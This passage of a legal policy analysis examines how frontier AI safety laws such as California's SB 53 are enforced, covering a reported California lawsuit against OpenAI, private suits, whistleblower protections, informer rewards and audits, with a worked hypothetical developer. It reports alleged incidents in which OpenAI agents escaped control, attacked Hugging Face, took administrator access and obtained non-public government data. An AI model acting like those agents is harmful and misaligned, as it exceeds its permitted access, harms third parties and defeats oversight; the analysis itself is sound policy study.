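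The second claim is public nuisance, which in California law means conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a neighbourhood's air. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. The state also cites incidents other than Hugging Face. In one, according to the complaint, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. In another, in June 2026, OpenAI models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

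A public nuisance claim suits the state's purpose because a judge can order a company to remove a danger before it injures more people. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 California's Court of Appeal upheld much of a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. The claim against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance in one respect, since it concerns what the company's own agents allegedly did to other people's computers rather than a product it had sold.

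California is asking for four things:

- a court order that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes it;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition;
- disgorgement of the profits from the alleged misconduct;
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

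Of these remedies, the order matters most to anyone who wants safer testing. The penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size if a court counted only the testing incidents, and any profit OpenAI made from careless testing is hard to estimate. The state might argue that weak safeguards let OpenAI finish its models sooner, but it would have to put a figure on the time saved.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state further alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

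OpenAI denies this. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had identified no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks before the subpoena, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

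Both accounts could be accurate. A company can brief officials repeatedly and still withhold the internal messages that would show who knew about the escaped agents and when. The only documents the complaint mentions receiving from OpenAI are external communications, which are the least likely to show this. If the state's description is right, the subpoena failed to produce the most useful evidence in seven weeks, and the lawsuit gives the office another chance to get it through discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case's two main benefits could be a fuller account of the events and a court order to improve OpenAI's monitoring.

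Pusateri also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Other developers have disclosed escapes by their own agents. That is a reason for the state to look at those developers too, and Bonta's office has announced that it is monitoring compliance across the industry. But the complaint is a weak defence for OpenAI, because a company that broke the law is still liable even if others did the same.

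Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that the losses of control OpenAI reported to his office are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter the week of the filing, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

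### Why the claims do not rest on SB 53

California passed SB 53 to deal with dangerous frontier models, but the state's largest case about such models relies on older law. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the nuisance statute. SB 53 is not mentioned in the caption, the introduction or IBTimes UK's account of the claims. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the UCL treats a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice.

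The office has not publicly explained the choice, but several limits in the statute may explain it. One is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

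The reporting threshold only partly explains Bonta's choice of claims, since SB 53 also punishes false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow a framework. Those claims would have been harder to prove. The state would have had to connect each statement to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and OpenAI could have invoked the good-faith exception. The UCL requires only that a statement be likely to deceive the public. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would also have reopened the argument over ambiguous wording that began with GPT-5.3-Codex.

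SB 53 also provides only for monetary penalties, while the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. Bonta's office had prepared for this use of the UCL when it reminded AI developers, in its *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, that the legislature had intentionally written the UCL in broad language and that other existing laws also applied to them.

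A single SB 53 violation, however, can carry a $1 million penalty, 400 times the UCL's $2,500, so a state interested mainly in the size of the penalty would have tried to include an SB 53 claim. The attorney general's office may add one later if discovery reveals a clear breach of OpenAI's framework. Until then, developers will learn little from the case about how courts interpret SB 53.

### What general consumer law reaches in other states

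Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. He called it the first state-led lawsuit against them, Fortune (2026) reported. He sued under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and common law, the rules that courts have developed through their decisions. The complaint runs to more than 80 pages and contains ten counts, according to PPC Land.

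The Florida case is about ordinary users. The state alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings, falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and put releasing it quickly ahead of safety. The Florida Attorney General's Office also claims that ChatGPT encourages harms including self-harm and violence, and accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children without meaningful parental oversight. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of eight states filed similar lawsuits in courts across the country. No court has decided these allegations either.

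According to Myrow, fifteen states besides California have taken the more modest step of demanding that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. The demand puts OpenAI on notice that it may be sued, so a court could punish it for destroying relevant documents. This keeps the evidence available while each state decides whether to sue, but does not require OpenAI to hand anything over.

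Attorneys general can therefore use general consumer law to challenge both what a developer tells the public and how it tests its models, even in states without a frontier statute. They mainly need to show deception or unfairness that a court can recognise. They would have much less basis for a case against a developer that published a weak framework and followed it honestly, however dangerous its models were.

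When attorneys general in several states can sue, a serious violation is more likely to lead to a lawsuit, because if one declines to act, another may. But courts in different states could order incompatible changes to the same model. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 itself, so developers need to follow only one office's reading of the act, provided that office tells them what it is.

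### A public mandate and a small staff

An attorney general is supposed to protect the public, including people who have no contract with a developer and could not prove a loss. This role suits cases about catastrophic risk, because most of the people in danger are not customers. A private plaintiff usually wants compensation and may drop the case once the developer offers enough money, whereas a state can refuse to settle until the developer agrees to better safeguards.

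The office also needs people who understand the technology. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name: one senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. OpenAI can hire many more lawyers and employs the engineers who built the systems in dispute. Jenner & Block's November 2025 description of Bonta's plan to hire technical staff suggests a handful of specialists. They would not work on SB 53 alone, because California has also passed laws on training data, the labelling of AI-generated material and digital copies of performers, with compliance dates from 2026 to 2028.

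Expertise matters most when the state asks for an injunction. According to Johnson, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. To show that such monitoring is inadequate, the state's lawyers have to explain what adequate monitoring would look like. If they win, a judge can appoint an outside expert to check that the company has installed it, but the attorney general's office still needs enough knowledge to notice when the expert or the company is wrong.

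The office may struggle to hire, and it may also choose not to act. In April 2025 it declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, writing that it did not see how his action served the public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*). That refusal was easy to defend, since Musk owns a competing AI company. But the same discretion allows an attorney general to ignore a strong case without giving reasons.

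California's voters elect their Attorney General every four years, so a candidate who wants attention has a reason to sue a famous company. That incentive favours cases with a dramatic incident or sympathetic victims over a missed test that harmed nobody, even though the missed test is the kind of violation SB 53 was written to catch. A successor with different views can also settle a case on easy terms or drop it.

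The state's finances create pressure in the opposite direction. An August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this investment helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. The governor and legislators, rather than the attorney general, write the budget, and they have a strong interest in keeping those two companies in the state.

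California sued OpenAI, which counts against the idea that the industry is too valuable for the state to confront. But it sued after an attack that had drawn worldwide attention, so the case provides little evidence of what the attorney general's office would do about a violation that only a few employees knew about.

The earlier estimate of p, the chance of a penalty, assumed that the Attorney General's office sues whenever it has a case. If the hypothetical developer thinks the office would sue only half the time, p falls from 20% to 10% and the fine needed to offset $77 million rises from $385 million to $770 million. If it expects the office to sue a quarter of the time, the fine has to exceed $1.5 billion.

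### Clinical trials: violations in plain sight

American clinical trial law shows how low that chance can fall even when anyone can see the violation. A 2007 statute requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the main measurements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from sponsors that fail to comply after a warning.

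DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (41%). Including late reports, 2,686 trials (64%) had results, which left more than 1,500 without any. A computer program could find the overdue trials from public records with almost no effort, but the FDA had not imposed any fines.

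The agency issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, more than three years after the first results under the current rules were due. By then, it had sent more than 40 preliminary letters to other sponsors. In the notice, the agency threatened a fine but did not impose one.

A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million over a year, more than most sponsors would save by not preparing a results summary. The fine was large enough, at least to outweigh the savings on paperwork, but sponsors could ignore it because they had seen no one pay it.

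Companies nevertheless reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Fines cannot explain these differences. Large sponsors probably have staff and routines for meeting deadlines, and they may care more about their standing with regulators, whose approval they need for their next product. Frontier developers also have compliance staff, but no state official has to approve their next model.

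The comparison is imperfect because the FDA has thousands of trials to watch, many of them run by hospitals it would be reluctant to fine, while California's Attorney General has only a handful of large developers. An elected official also gains more from taking on one of those developers than an agency gains from fining a hospital. Still, the FDA's experience shows that making violations visible is not enough to produce penalties. An attorney general who wants developers to take SB 53's paperwork duties seriously would do well to bring an early case over a missing or late document, even if the penalty is small.

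### Challenges from developers and from Washington

A developer can also challenge in court a law that a state might enforce against it. In late 2025 Musk's company xAI sued Bonta in federal court to stop him from enforcing AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, to block that state's AI Act. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes both suits as constitutional challenges.

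Laws that require disclosure are especially open to two constitutional objections, and a developer could raise both against SB 53. One is that the state is forcing a company to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. The other is that the state is taking trade secrets without compensation. The state would have reasonable answers, because the act lets each developer write its framework in its own words and redact trade secrets. But a judge who thought the objections might succeed could stop the state from enforcing the act while the case continued.

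The UCL is a much safer basis for enforcement because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements and companies have litigated the law's meaning for decades. This may be another reason Bonta relied on it against OpenAI, although nobody in his office has said so.

The other threat is federal preemption, in which a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025, Congress rejected a first proposal to block state AI laws. Later that year, California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general wrote to oppose a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Congress left the provision out of the final bill.

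The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into preempting state AI laws, which Bonta opposed. An inquiry collects comments and does not change the law by itself. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

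When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Congress was still debating how to regulate AI. One proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

If a future federal law displaced only state statutes written specifically for AI, California would lose SB 53's penalties and reporting duties but could still pursue a case over misleading safety claims under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL). It would have to build that case without the published frameworks that SB 53 now requires from developers, unless the federal law required something similar. A broader federal law that also barred states from using general statutes against AI developers would block both SB 53 enforcement and UCL cases.

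### The invented case before an attorney general

An engineer at the hypothetical developer might contact the Attorney General on the day the company releases its model without the promised filter. The office could then request a few records, such as the filter's test log and the messages in which managers approved the release. This narrow request is harder for a company to resist than a demand for every incident it knows about.

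Even so, the lawsuit would come too late to make the developer add the filter. Bonta took about seven weeks from his subpoena to his complaint against OpenAI, which was quick for a case of that size. If the office served a subpoena on the first day and moved at the same speed, it would sue three weeks after the developer had added the filter. By then, a judge would have little reason to order the model off the market, and a nuisance claim would be weak because the danger would have passed without harming anyone.

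The remaining remedies are monetary. The state could seek up to $2 million under SB 53 for two violations, the broken promise and the false transparency report. It could also seek disgorgement of the $77 million profit under the UCL. If those were the only consequences, the developer would wait for the filter only if it thought it had at least a 97% chance of losing.

If the evidence were strong, UCL penalties could raise the total fine enough to make the early release unprofitable. When an engineer supplies documents and the framework names the filter and the test it must pass, p is about 86%. If the court also orders disgorgement, the fine then has to reach only about $13 million. The developer sent its false report to 5,000 business customers, so a court that treated each copy as a violation and imposed the full $2,500 for each could reach $12.5 million under the UCL. The $2 million under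 SB 53 would bring the total to $14.5 million, which is just enough. At the $1,250 rate that Johnson & Johnson paid, the total would be $8.25 million and the early release would still be profitable.

All of this assumes the Attorney General is certain to sue. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the office will be too busy, cautious or uninterested to bring a case in which nobody was hurt, the necessary fine rises from about $13 million to about $103 million.

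## Private lawsuits

A developer would face more risk if customers, employees or injured people could sue when the Attorney General does not, but the three legislatures mostly chose not to let them.

New York's and Illinois's laws each state that they create no private right of action over violations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not mention private suits over the safety duties, and California courts usually read such silence against the plaintiff. In *Mayron v. Google*, a dispute over automatically renewing subscriptions, the California Court of Appeal (2020) held that private parties could not sue under the renewal statute because it lacked "clear, understandable, unmistakable terms" allowing them to. A customer who sued directly under SB 53 over a missing filter would almost certainly lose for the same reason.

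Most private plaintiffs therefore have to look for a claim in older law, which all three statutes leave intact.

### Employees punished for reporting

SB 53 does create one private claim, for covered employees whose developer punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation.

Suppose the invented developer fires the engineer who sent the filter's test log to the Attorney General. She can ask a judge for a temporary order reinstating her while the case continues. Plaintiffs normally have to show that they are likely to win to get such an order, but she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must also consider whether the firing would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in effect during an appeal.

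Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower who sues under the act can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. The act's text supports the narrower reading, since it mentions fees and injunctions but not damages.

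The disagreement may not matter much to the engineer, because SB 53 lets her combine its remedies with those of other laws. California's general whistleblower statute makes the employer liable for damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, and lets an employee who wins recover attorney fees, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the act's protection of internal reports and its requirement to post notices of employees' rights. But the act protects only employees, which could exclude a contractor who tests models for the developer.

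The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as it stood before final passage, bans retaliation in terms close to those of California's law but leaves out that law's provisions on fees and temporary orders. It also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to cover reports about frontier AI violations, so an employee would sue under that act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on employees, who must rely on the state's general labour law.

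A retaliation suit is mainly about how the company treated the employee. The engineer can win if she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, even if a court never decides whether the filter was missing. The developer then compensates her but pays nothing for the early release.

### Borrowing SB 53 for an unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) gives customers an indirect way to sue, because private plaintiffs as well as the state can bring claims over an "unlawful" business practice.

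In *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) over violations of a criminal statute that only public prosecutors could enforce directly. The for-profit company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children and asked for $10 billion in restitution, payable to the state. The court reasoned that the company was enforcing the UCL and using the criminal statute only to show that the sales were unlawful.

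Fifteen years later, in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a federal law on bank disclosures, although Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue for damages. The court held that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. It also relied on a clause in which Congress had preserved state laws consistent with the federal one.

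A developer would argue that SB 53 bars private claims by giving enforcement to the Attorney General alone. The plaintiff could answer that the act lets only the Attorney General seek the penalty but expressly leaves other remedies in place.

Lawyers disagree about *Rose*. Seyfarth Shaw, which advises employers, treats it as an exception to a general rule against UCL claims where legislators meant to bar private enforcement. ZwillGen's *How Safe Is the Harbor* reads the case law more broadly, as allowing UCL claims even where the underlying statute forbids private suits, unless a specific safe harbour applies. SB 53's clause on other remedies gives a plaintiff a good argument on either reading, but no court has ruled on it.

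The need to show a personal loss is a harder obstacle for plaintiffs. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64, which ended UCL suits by private plaintiffs who had lost nothing. Under the California Supreme Court's *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the violation. The customer in *Mayron* failed this test too, because he had not alleged that Google's missing disclosures led him to pay, according to Midpage's summary of *Mayron v. Google LLC*.

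Most lawsuits by the hypothetical developer's customers would fail for the same reason. Someone who used the model to draft letters got what they paid for, whether or not it had a filter against biological weapons. A bank that chose the model because of the false transparency report has a better claim, because it can argue that it would have paid less or bought from a competitor if it had known the truth. In 2011 the state's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a lawsuit by people who had bought locks wrongly labelled as made in the United States.

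But the bank does not need SB 53, because the UCL also prohibits fraudulent practices. In *Zhang v. Superior Court*, decided the same day as *Rose*, the California Supreme Court allowed a policyholder to sue an insurer over false advertising even though she had no private claim under the insurance statute. Borrowing SB 53 therefore adds little for customers who were misled, and those who were not misled usually have no loss to sue over.

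It could matter more for watchdog groups. The court in *Aetna* held that an association can count staff time as a loss if the time was spent responding to the conduct as part of its existing mission, rather than preparing a lawsuit. A group that had spent weeks warning hospitals about the missing filter might qualify. That would be a significant extension, because the group could ask for an injunction without finding a customer who had lost money.

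Private plaintiffs can obtain only injunctions and restitution under the UCL. Restitution is the return of what customers paid, usually less the value of what they received. The hypothetical model brings in $154 million in four weeks. If the missing filter made it worth 10% less to every customer, they could recover at most $15.4 million.

Many customers could not join a class action because companies' terms often require them to take disputes to private arbitration, one at a time. The US Supreme Court upheld such terms in 2011. California's Supreme Court limited their effect in 2017, when it refused to enforce terms that waived a customer's right to seek an injunction protecting the public. A customer may therefore find it easier to pursue an order to fix the model than to pursue money.

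Large buyers can protect themselves better by contract. A hospital could require the developer to promise in the purchase agreement that it has followed its framework and that a named filter is running. If the promise is false, the hospital can sue for breach of contract without relying on SB 53 or the UCL. But the developer will usually try to limit its liability to the fees paid, and a small customer has no power to negotiate.

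Investors in a publicly traded developer can also sue under federal securities law over a false statement that inflated the share price, if the price fell when the truth came out. If the company has many products, news of one missing filter may not lower the price enough for investors to prove a loss.

### Negligence after someone is hurt

Private law is more useful once somebody is injured. A victim can sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence law is older than the frontier statutes and applies without them. The hard part is deciding what care was reasonable, and a developer's framework may help a jury decide.

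The weaker version of the argument is that the broken promise is evidence of negligence. The developer wrote that a model this capable should not be released without a filter, so it understood the danger and knew of a precaution. California courts have long allowed juries to consider a defendant's own safety rules in this way. A jury may still decide that the rule required more than reasonable care, or that the developer had good reason to break it.

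In the more ambitious version, the court would presume negligence from the violation. In an animal cruelty case, the California Court of Appeal described how a plaintiff can use the breach of a criminal statute to establish a breach of the standard of care. California's Evidence Code extends this idea to statutes and regulations generally. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant broke the rule, that the violation caused the injury, and that the rule was meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the plaintiff.

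A victim of a biological attack would probably satisfy the last two conditions, but the first is open to dispute. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework, so a developer that violates its framework also violates the statute. The developer would answer that it wrote the framework itself and that legislators never decided what care a frontier model requires. Both sides could cite a legislative finding that describes the act's aim as "more transparency" and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". The reference to "due care" suggests that legislators expected ordinary negligence law to keep operating alongside the act.

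Causation may be the greatest difficulty. The victim has to show that the filter would probably have stopped the attacker, who might have got past it or found the information elsewhere. Courts also do not always hold a company responsible for a crime that an attacker committed independently. The New York State Senate wrote a clause into the amended RAISE Act that preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

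Negligence law also prevents many people from recovering financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage facility recover lost income from the operator, because the leak had not damaged their property. A court could deny a claim from a shop that closed for a month during an outbreak for the same reason.

| Question about SB 53 | Answer | How certain |
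|---|---|---|
| Can a customer sue directly under the act over a broken framework? | No | Follows from settled rules on statutes that do not mention private suits |
| Can a private plaintiff collect the $1 million penalty? | No | Settled by the text |
| Can a covered employee sue over retaliation? | Yes | Settled, except whether the act itself provides damages |
| Can a UCL claim borrow a violation of the act? | Probably | Inference from *Stop Youth Addiction* and *Rose* |
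| Must a private UCL plaintiff have lost money or property? | Yes | Settled |
| Can a watchdog group count its staff time as that loss? | Possibly | Inference from the *Aetna* case |
| Is a broken framework evidence of negligence? | Probably | Inference from cases on companies' own safety rules |
| Does it create a presumption of negligence? | Unclear | No court has decided |

### Biometric privacy: a law that anyone affected can enforce

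Self-certification is supposed to catch a broken promise before it leads to a disaster. Negligence suits come too late for that, and UCL suits require a loss, which most people do not suffer when a safeguard is briefly missing. Legislators can remove the loss requirement by letting each affected person recover a fixed sum, known as statutory damages, as Illinois has done for biometric data.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires companies to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue and recover $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or their actual loss if that is higher, plus attorneys' fees.

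Few people sued under the law at first. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for a mother whose 14-year-old son had given his thumbprint for a season pass at a Six Flags amusement park. The court held that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Plaintiffs have since filed well over a thousand suits, many of them by workers who clocked in with a fingerprint.

Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over a feature that recognised faces in users' photographs, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. Google paid $100 million over a similar feature, and TikTok paid $92 million to settle biometric and other privacy claims. In the first case to reach a jury, in 2022, the railway company BNSF faced a judgment of $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and the company settled for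 $75 million.

Texas's 2009 biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue. The office brought its first case under the law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. Private plaintiffs in Illinois had sued over the same feature in 2015, but Texas obtained far more money than they did, $1.4 billion in 2024. On this evidence, private plaintiffs sue sooner and more often, while a determined attorney general can win a larger sum from one defendant. Two states are a small sample, though, and the Illinois suits may have shown Texas that the case was worth bringing.

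BIPA's weakness was the way courts counted violations. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to use the company's computers and see her pay records. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that each scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former employees, or nearly $1.8 million each. The majority answered that judges could award less and suggested that legislators reconsider the law.

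Illinois legislators amended the state's biometric privacy law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. At $1,000 each, White Castle's 9,500 workers could claim $9.5 million, and the company settled for about $9.4 million. Legislators who write a private right of action for AI should define a violation from the start. SB 53 leaves "violation" undefined, which would cause the same problem if there were millions of plaintiffs.

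Private plaintiffs can more easily enforce duties when they can prove a violation with little inside information. A worker knows that her employer scanned her finger, and the employer either has her signed consent or does not, so her lawyer can prove the violation for her and for thousands of colleagues. A customer of an AI company cannot see whether a filter is running, and the company's framework may not clearly define the filter. Statutory damages would let the customer recover money without proving a loss, but she would still need evidence of a violation.

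Private lawsuits would work better for duties toward identifiable users. A 2026 AI privacy bill in the Illinois General Assembly would require companies to get a user's written consent before sharing certain information with third parties, and would let users sue over violations.

### Rewards for informers who sue for the state

Employees are the most likely to have the evidence, but they usually have nothing to gain from coming forward. The federal False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, addresses this by paying people who expose fraud against the government.

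The informer files a lawsuit in the government's name. The complaint stays secret at first, and the informer must give the Justice Department their evidence. The department has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, and it often takes years. If it takes over, the informer normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the informer can continue alone and receives 25% to 30% of any recovery. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

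Informers filed 979 suits under the act in the 2024 fiscal year and 1,297 in 2025, according to the Justice Department. Total recoveries, including those from cases the government began itself, rose from more than $2.9 billion to a record of more than $6.8 billion. These totals include settlements and judgments, and defendants have appealed some of the judgments. Most of the money comes from health care. The figures show that rewards bring in cases, but they do not measure how much fraud the act prevents.

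If an AI developer's contract with a federal agency required it to follow its safety framework, and it claimed payment while hiding a violation, an employee could already sue under the federal False Claims Act. The employee would have to prove that the requirement mattered to the agency. Courts count it against the employee if the agency knew of the violation and kept paying. California has its own False Claims Act for fraud against the state. Neither law covers a false transparency report to the public if no government money is involved.

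California's Private Attorneys General Act already lets employees sue employers on the state's behalf over labour violations and share the penalties with the state. The California Legislature (2025) gave courts in these cases the same discretion over penalties that the state's labour agency has.

A similar right for frontier AI could cover the false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and framework compliance that SB 53 already prohibits. Limiting it to those statements would mean courts don't have to hear a private suit over every disputed safeguard. The informer would file in secret and give the evidence to the Attorney General, who would have a fixed period to take the case, leave it to the informer or ask a judge to dismiss it.

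The size of the informer's reward needs more thought, because a false safety statement may cost the state nothing, and tripling a loss of zero would leave nothing to share. A share of a $1 million penalty would be a poor reward for risking a career at a frontier developer, and few lawyers would take such a case. Legislators could instead base the penalty on the developer's profit from the violation. But the reward would then grow while the violation continued, which could tempt an informer to wait. Giving a smaller share to informers who delay would reduce that temptation.

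Informer suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that people who bring them exercise federal executive power without a proper appointment, and the ruling was appealed. The federal rule about appointments would not apply to a California statute, but defendants could raise similar objections under the state's constitution.

### Industry's objections

Businesses fear that private lawyers will sue for money whether or not anyone was harmed. The history of the UCL gives this fear some support. In *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.*, Lucky Stores, a supermarket chain, pointed out that another court had expressed concern about evidence that the plaintiff's lawyers had sought payments from some companies before filing suit. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, called UCL litigation "a growth industry" and quoted a study that criticised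 its "unbridled standing".

Her warning proved reasonable. In 2002 and 2003 a small law firm, the Trevor Law Group, sued hundreds of car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Its lawyers gave up their licences. *California Prop. 64 Reins In Victimless Unfair Competition Consumer Lawsuits* traces how events in those years led to the ballot measure that now requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

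Critics repeated their warnings after *Rose* and *Zhang*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rose, et al. v. Bank of America* describes its argument, in a case over an undisclosed $3 bank fee, that plaintiffs could "plead around" a decision not to let them sue. Pacific Legal Foundation's *California's ever-expanding Unfair Competition Law* predicted a wave of new cases against insurers.

These abuses are less likely against frontier developers. A repair shop may pay $3,000 because a lawyer would cost more, while a developer with $500 million in revenue can afford to fight a weak case. Cases like White Castle's are a more serious concern, because the potential damages can be so large that even a company with a good defence may settle. The size of the settlement then depends more on how courts count violations than on how much danger the company caused.

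Industry's best argument against private lawsuits is that they would discourage candour. If every customer could sue, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have cut the admissions of ambiguity and limited testing from the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and the public would have learned less about the model. A rule that penalised only knowingly false statements would reduce this risk, because admitting doubt would help the developer's defence.

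Supporters of private suits reply that public enforcers may act late or never. Texas, for example, took 13 years to bring its first biometric case. Private suits also cost the state little, since the plaintiffs' lawyers pay for the investigation and risk getting nothing back. Courts still have to hear every suit, however, and informer suits save the state less because government lawyers also have to review each one.

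Politics may matter as much as these arguments. SB 53 gave customers no right to sue, yet the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### The invented case before private plaintiffs

Under current law, private lawsuits would put little additional pressure on the hypothetical developer. The engineer can sue only if the company punishes her, and nobody has a negligence claim because nobody was hurt during the four weeks without the filter.

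The 5,000 business customers that received the false report have the best case. Suppose each paid $10,000 for the four weeks and can show that the access was worth 10% less than the report implied. Each has then lost $1,000, which is too little to sue over individually, but together they could bring a class action worth $5 million. Even if they were certain to win, the developer would keep almost all of its $77 million profit.

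The prospect of being sued over an injury also adds little deterrence. If an attack would cause $1 billion in damage and the victims were certain to recover all of it, the release would have to raise the chance of an attack by 7.7 percentage points for the expected damages to offset the developer's profit. A larger disaster would lower that threshold, but only until the damages exceeded what the developer could pay.

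Even small statutory damages per person could change the result. If the model had 8.3 million individual subscribers and a suit had a 20% chance of success, an award of about $46 to each subscriber would make the early release unprofitable. If it had only the 5,000 business customers, each award would have to be $77,000. The model would be equally dangerous in both cases, so the number of customers is a poor basis for the penalty.

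Giving informers a right to sue would reduce the developer's main advantage, its control of the evidence. The chance of a penalty is 20% without the engineer's documents and 54% with them. If a reward gave her a 50% chance of coming forward, the overall chance of a penalty would rise to 37%. A penalty of three times the profit, or $231 million, would then have an expected value of about $85 million, enough to make the developer wait for the filter. Under SB 53's limit of $2 million for the two violations, the same rise from 20% to 37% would increase the expected penalty only from $400,000 to $740,000.

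## Audits by independent auditors and by regulators

An auditor can ask for the test log of a filter that a developer promised, without waiting for an engineer to risk her career by handing it over. How much auditors find and report depends heavily on who appointed them. A developer chooses and pays an independent auditor, but it cannot choose a regulator's inspector or replace one who asks awkward questions.

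Illinois will rely on independent auditors, while the European Union relies mainly on a public authority. New York has created a supervisory office that so far works from documents the developers write. California has set rules for auditors, but frontier developers do not have to hire them.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

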